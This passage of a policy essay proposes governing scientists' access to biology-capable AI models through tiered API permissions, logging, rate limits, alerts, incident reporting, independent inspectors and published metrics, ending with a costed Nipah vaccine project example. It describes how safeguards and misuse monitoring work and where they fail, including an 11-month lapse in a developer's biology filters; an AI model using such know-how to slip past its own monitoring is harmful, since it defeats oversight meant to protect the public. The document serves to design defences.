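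All of this creates extra work for academic developers, with little reward. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that these committees have only recently begun to value open-source software. Most would not give credit for releasing a tool under restrictions and then paying to host it.

### What an API can record

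A thief can grow a new culture from a tiny sample, so the National Research Council called counting vials "unreliable and counter-productive" and recommended recording who has access, when, and for what purpose. An API can record all of that, as well as what the person did.

It also allows controls that a freezer does not:

- **Project permissions.** A group working on one virus can get help with that virus while questions about others stay blocked.
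- **Rate limits.** A cap on requests makes it harder to copy a large amount of sensitive material quickly.
- **Alerts.** Besides sudden surges and logins from unexpected places, software can flag heavy use in the week before someone leaves their job.
- **Suspension.** A provider can cut off an account in seconds. When the government suspends a laboratory's registration, the pathogens are still in the building.

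The nearest laboratory equivalent to AI logs is probably security camera footage. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that video monitoring as laboratories practised it was not effective. Watching live footage is expensive and takes staff who can recognise suspicious laboratory work, and some laboratories kept recordings for only a few weeks. Chan and colleagues write that logging is "only as useful as the processes that examine it", so AI logs could have the same problem.

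Suppose 2,000 people have Project access and each sends 50 requests a day. If software flags 0.1% of requests and each flagged request takes 15 minutes to review, the provider needs about three full-time reviewers. At a flag rate of 1%, it needs about 31. A provider under pressure to cut costs might lower the software's sensitivity instead of hiring 28 more reviewers.

A flag should normally pause only the flagged user's access to the restricted capability, and a reviewer should respond within one working day. If a false alarm could lock a whole laboratory out for a week, scientists would learn to avoid even useful questions that might trigger one.

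### Privacy and trade secrets

The same logs would reveal a drug company's projects to a competitor, or a scientist's idea before publication. Several of the alerts above use only the time, place and number of requests, so software can produce them without reading what anyone wrote. This protects confidentiality, but these alerts miss an attacker who sends a few requests a day from the office.

A reasonable balance is to monitor these patterns for everyone, let software scan the content, and let a person read it only after a flag or during an inspection. The provider could delete unflagged content after 30 days, which is already Anthropic's default period for Mythos users. The system should record which reviewer opens a session each time and why, so that an inspector can catch reviewers who open sessions out of curiosity.

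Some risks would remain. An employee of an AI company that also develops drugs could learn something valuable from a rival's flagged session, even after promising to keep it secret. Companies worried about this should be able to choose an outside reviewer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* also considers confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data even from the people who run the computer, but acknowledges that hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

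### Reporting mistakes

Experience with pathogen regulation shows that people report more problems when they think reporting is safe and hiding a problem is dangerous. GAO's *Biological Laboratories*, a review of safety reporting, suggested collecting reports of smaller problems, which can give early warning of larger ones, and granting limited immunity to encourage reporting. For a national system covering all biological laboratories, it favoured voluntary reporting by any worker.

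AI programs should require developers and institutions to report confirmed misuse, stolen accounts and failed safeguards within 24 hours. They should also let anyone, including contractors and students, report a near miss in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. Immunity should cover honest mistakes, such as leaving an account open, but not deliberate misuse or a cover-up.

Near misses matter because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's biology filters did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. A contractor who got a surprisingly detailed answer might have alerted Anthropic sooner, but only if they knew the filters should have blocked the answer and had somewhere to report it.

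### Inspectors and auditors

Inspectors need to understand the work they inspect. One laboratory told the National Research Council about an inspector who rejected its "Emergency Response Plan" because the checklist listed an "Incident Response Plan". The inspector accepted the plan after the laboratory changed its title. An inspector of biological AI use should be able to tell whether a series of requests makes sense for a vaccine project, and that requires training in both biology and AI.

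Inspections should also concentrate on the most dangerous uses, which GAO found the select agent program had never formally identified. If there are 200 Project approvals and an inspector can examine 40 a year, choosing at random gives each project a 20% chance of inspection. If the inspector instead picks 30 from the 50 riskiest, each of those has a 60% chance, and the other ten inspections give each of the remaining 150 about a 7% chance. Some random inspections are worth keeping, because a dishonest user could otherwise avoid inspection by making a project look low-risk.

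Inspectors can also test an AI developer's monitoring in a way that would be reckless with pathogens. They can open undercover accounts, imitate someone misusing the system, and count how often the developer notices. They can ask about harmless stand-ins that the safeguards treat as dangerous. If the developer caught 40 of 50 such accounts, its true detection rate for that kind of behaviour would probably be between 67% and 89%. Nobody has a comparable detection rate for thefts from laboratories.

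AI companies began giving outside evaluators internal access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

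This gives the evaluators much closer access than laboratory inspectors get from occasional visits. But the companies invited these evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. The evaluators specialise in testing and understanding AI models, so checking a program for biologists would also need people with laboratory experience.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further in one way, because it covers six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are due. The commitments are voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest similar to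 the one HHS had when it helped to oversee its own laboratories.

It would be better if the companies paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned the inspectors. The inspectors should be free to publish their findings, with redactions only for trade secrets and dangerous biological details, and someone other than the company should settle disputes about what to remove.

Several sets of inspectors could also give a company conflicting instructions, as happened to select agent laboratories. A 2010 reform, described in the White House fact sheet *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, directed departments to coordinate their inspections. AI inspectors would save everyone time if they agreed on one set of standards from the start.

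### Figures to publish

In 2009 the National Research Council complained that debate about the select agent rules relied on "dueling anecdotes". The government had estimated in 2005 that the rules would cost $16 million a year, or between $15,300 and $170,000 per facility. Four years later, it was still hard to say what each part of the program cost or how many researchers it had put off. AI programs could avoid this by publishing the following figures every six months:

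| Figure | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Applicants, by tier, country and type of institution | Who tries to get access |
| Refusals, reasons, appeals and reversals | How often the checks are wrong |
| Typical waiting time, and the wait for the slowest 10% | How much research time people lose |
| Withdrawals, and the reasons for them | Whether the burden drives people out |
| Flagged sessions and false alarms | What monitoring costs users |
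| Confirmed misuse, and how it came to light | Whether monitoring finds misuse before outsiders do |
| Share of undercover tests that the developer caught | How much monitoring misses |
| Hours when safeguards were not running | How reliable the protection is |
| Costs to developers and institutions | Who pays |

No single figure is enough to judge the monitoring. If it produced 100 flags on each of 250 working days and five confirmed cases a year, more than 99.9% of flags would be false alarms. It could still be worthwhile, because each false alarm takes only 15 minutes to clear. A rise in confirmed misuse could mean that more people are misusing the model or that the developer has become better at catching them, and the undercover tests would help to show which.

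A program also needs data from before it starts. A short survey of biologists could record what they use AI for and which projects they have dropped. If more qualified groups apply than a developer can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare the early groups' research with that of the groups still waiting.

### One vaccine project

For example, a six-person university group might spend 18 months designing a vaccine against Nipah virus, which can kill most of the people it infects in an outbreak. The group does not hold the virus, so it needs no federal registration. All six members already have Verified access, which is enough for reading papers, analysing data and most protein design.

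The model then refuses the group's request to predict which natural changes in the virus could make the vaccine fail. The same prediction could help someone who wanted the vaccine to fail. This kind of prediction is in the Project tier. A strict reading of BioTIER might deny it even to a verified scientist, because Nipah virus is a select agent, but a vaccine designer obviously needs it.

Only three of the six people need the capability. The head of the group names them in the application, describes the project in two pages, and attaches the grant letter. The university vouches for all three, and the government searches its records, with a deadline of 45 days. Two people get approval on day 20. The third, a postdoctoral researcher from abroad, waits until day 80 for records from their home country and keeps working with Verified access in the meantime.

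The three approved users can ask the model about Nipah virus and its close relatives, but questions about other dangerous viruses stay blocked. Each user can send up to 500 requests a day, and only through the API. Their approval carries over when the developer releases a better model in month four.

In month five, one account reaches its daily limit within an hour while being used from a country where the group has never worked. The software pauses that person's Project access. The reviewer phones and learns that the researcher started a large batch of predictions from a conference hotel. Access returns the next morning, and the developer records the alert as a false alarm.

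In month seven, a doctoral student borrows a colleague's login to finish an analysis. The colleague tells the university's responsible official, who reports it within 24 hours. The student completes a short course and applies for access properly. Neither the group nor the university loses anything. If the official had hidden the incident and an inspector had found out, the university could have lost its right to vouch for anyone.

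**Renewal and inspection.** Approval lasts six months, so the group must renew it twice. Since nothing important has changed, each renewal is a one-page form, and access continues while the developer reads it. In month ten, an independent inspector compares 50 of the group's sessions with its project description. The sessions match, but the inspector finds that one account stayed open for two weeks after its researcher left. The university then starts closing accounts automatically when researchers leave.

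Access stops in month 18 unless the group asks for an extension. By then the developer has deleted the unflagged sessions, and it keeps only the flagged ones and the record of who had access.

The cost would be modest:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Basic checks for six people at $50 | $300 |
| Full vetting for three people at $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Four person-months of waiting, at $6,000 a month and 10% lower productivity | $2,400 |
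| Five days of staff time on forms and the inspection, at $300 a day | $1,500 |
| Total | $10,200 |

Without a Verified tier, all six would need full vetting, at $12,000, and none could use the model for any biology while they waited. The loss from waiting would then be much greater than the 10% assumed here.

The system would probably not catch a group member who planned to misuse the predictions but asked only questions that suited the project. The permissions would at least limit that person to one family of viruses, and the log would help investigators afterwards. Preventing the misuse would depend on a colleague noticing something wrong and feeling able to report it.
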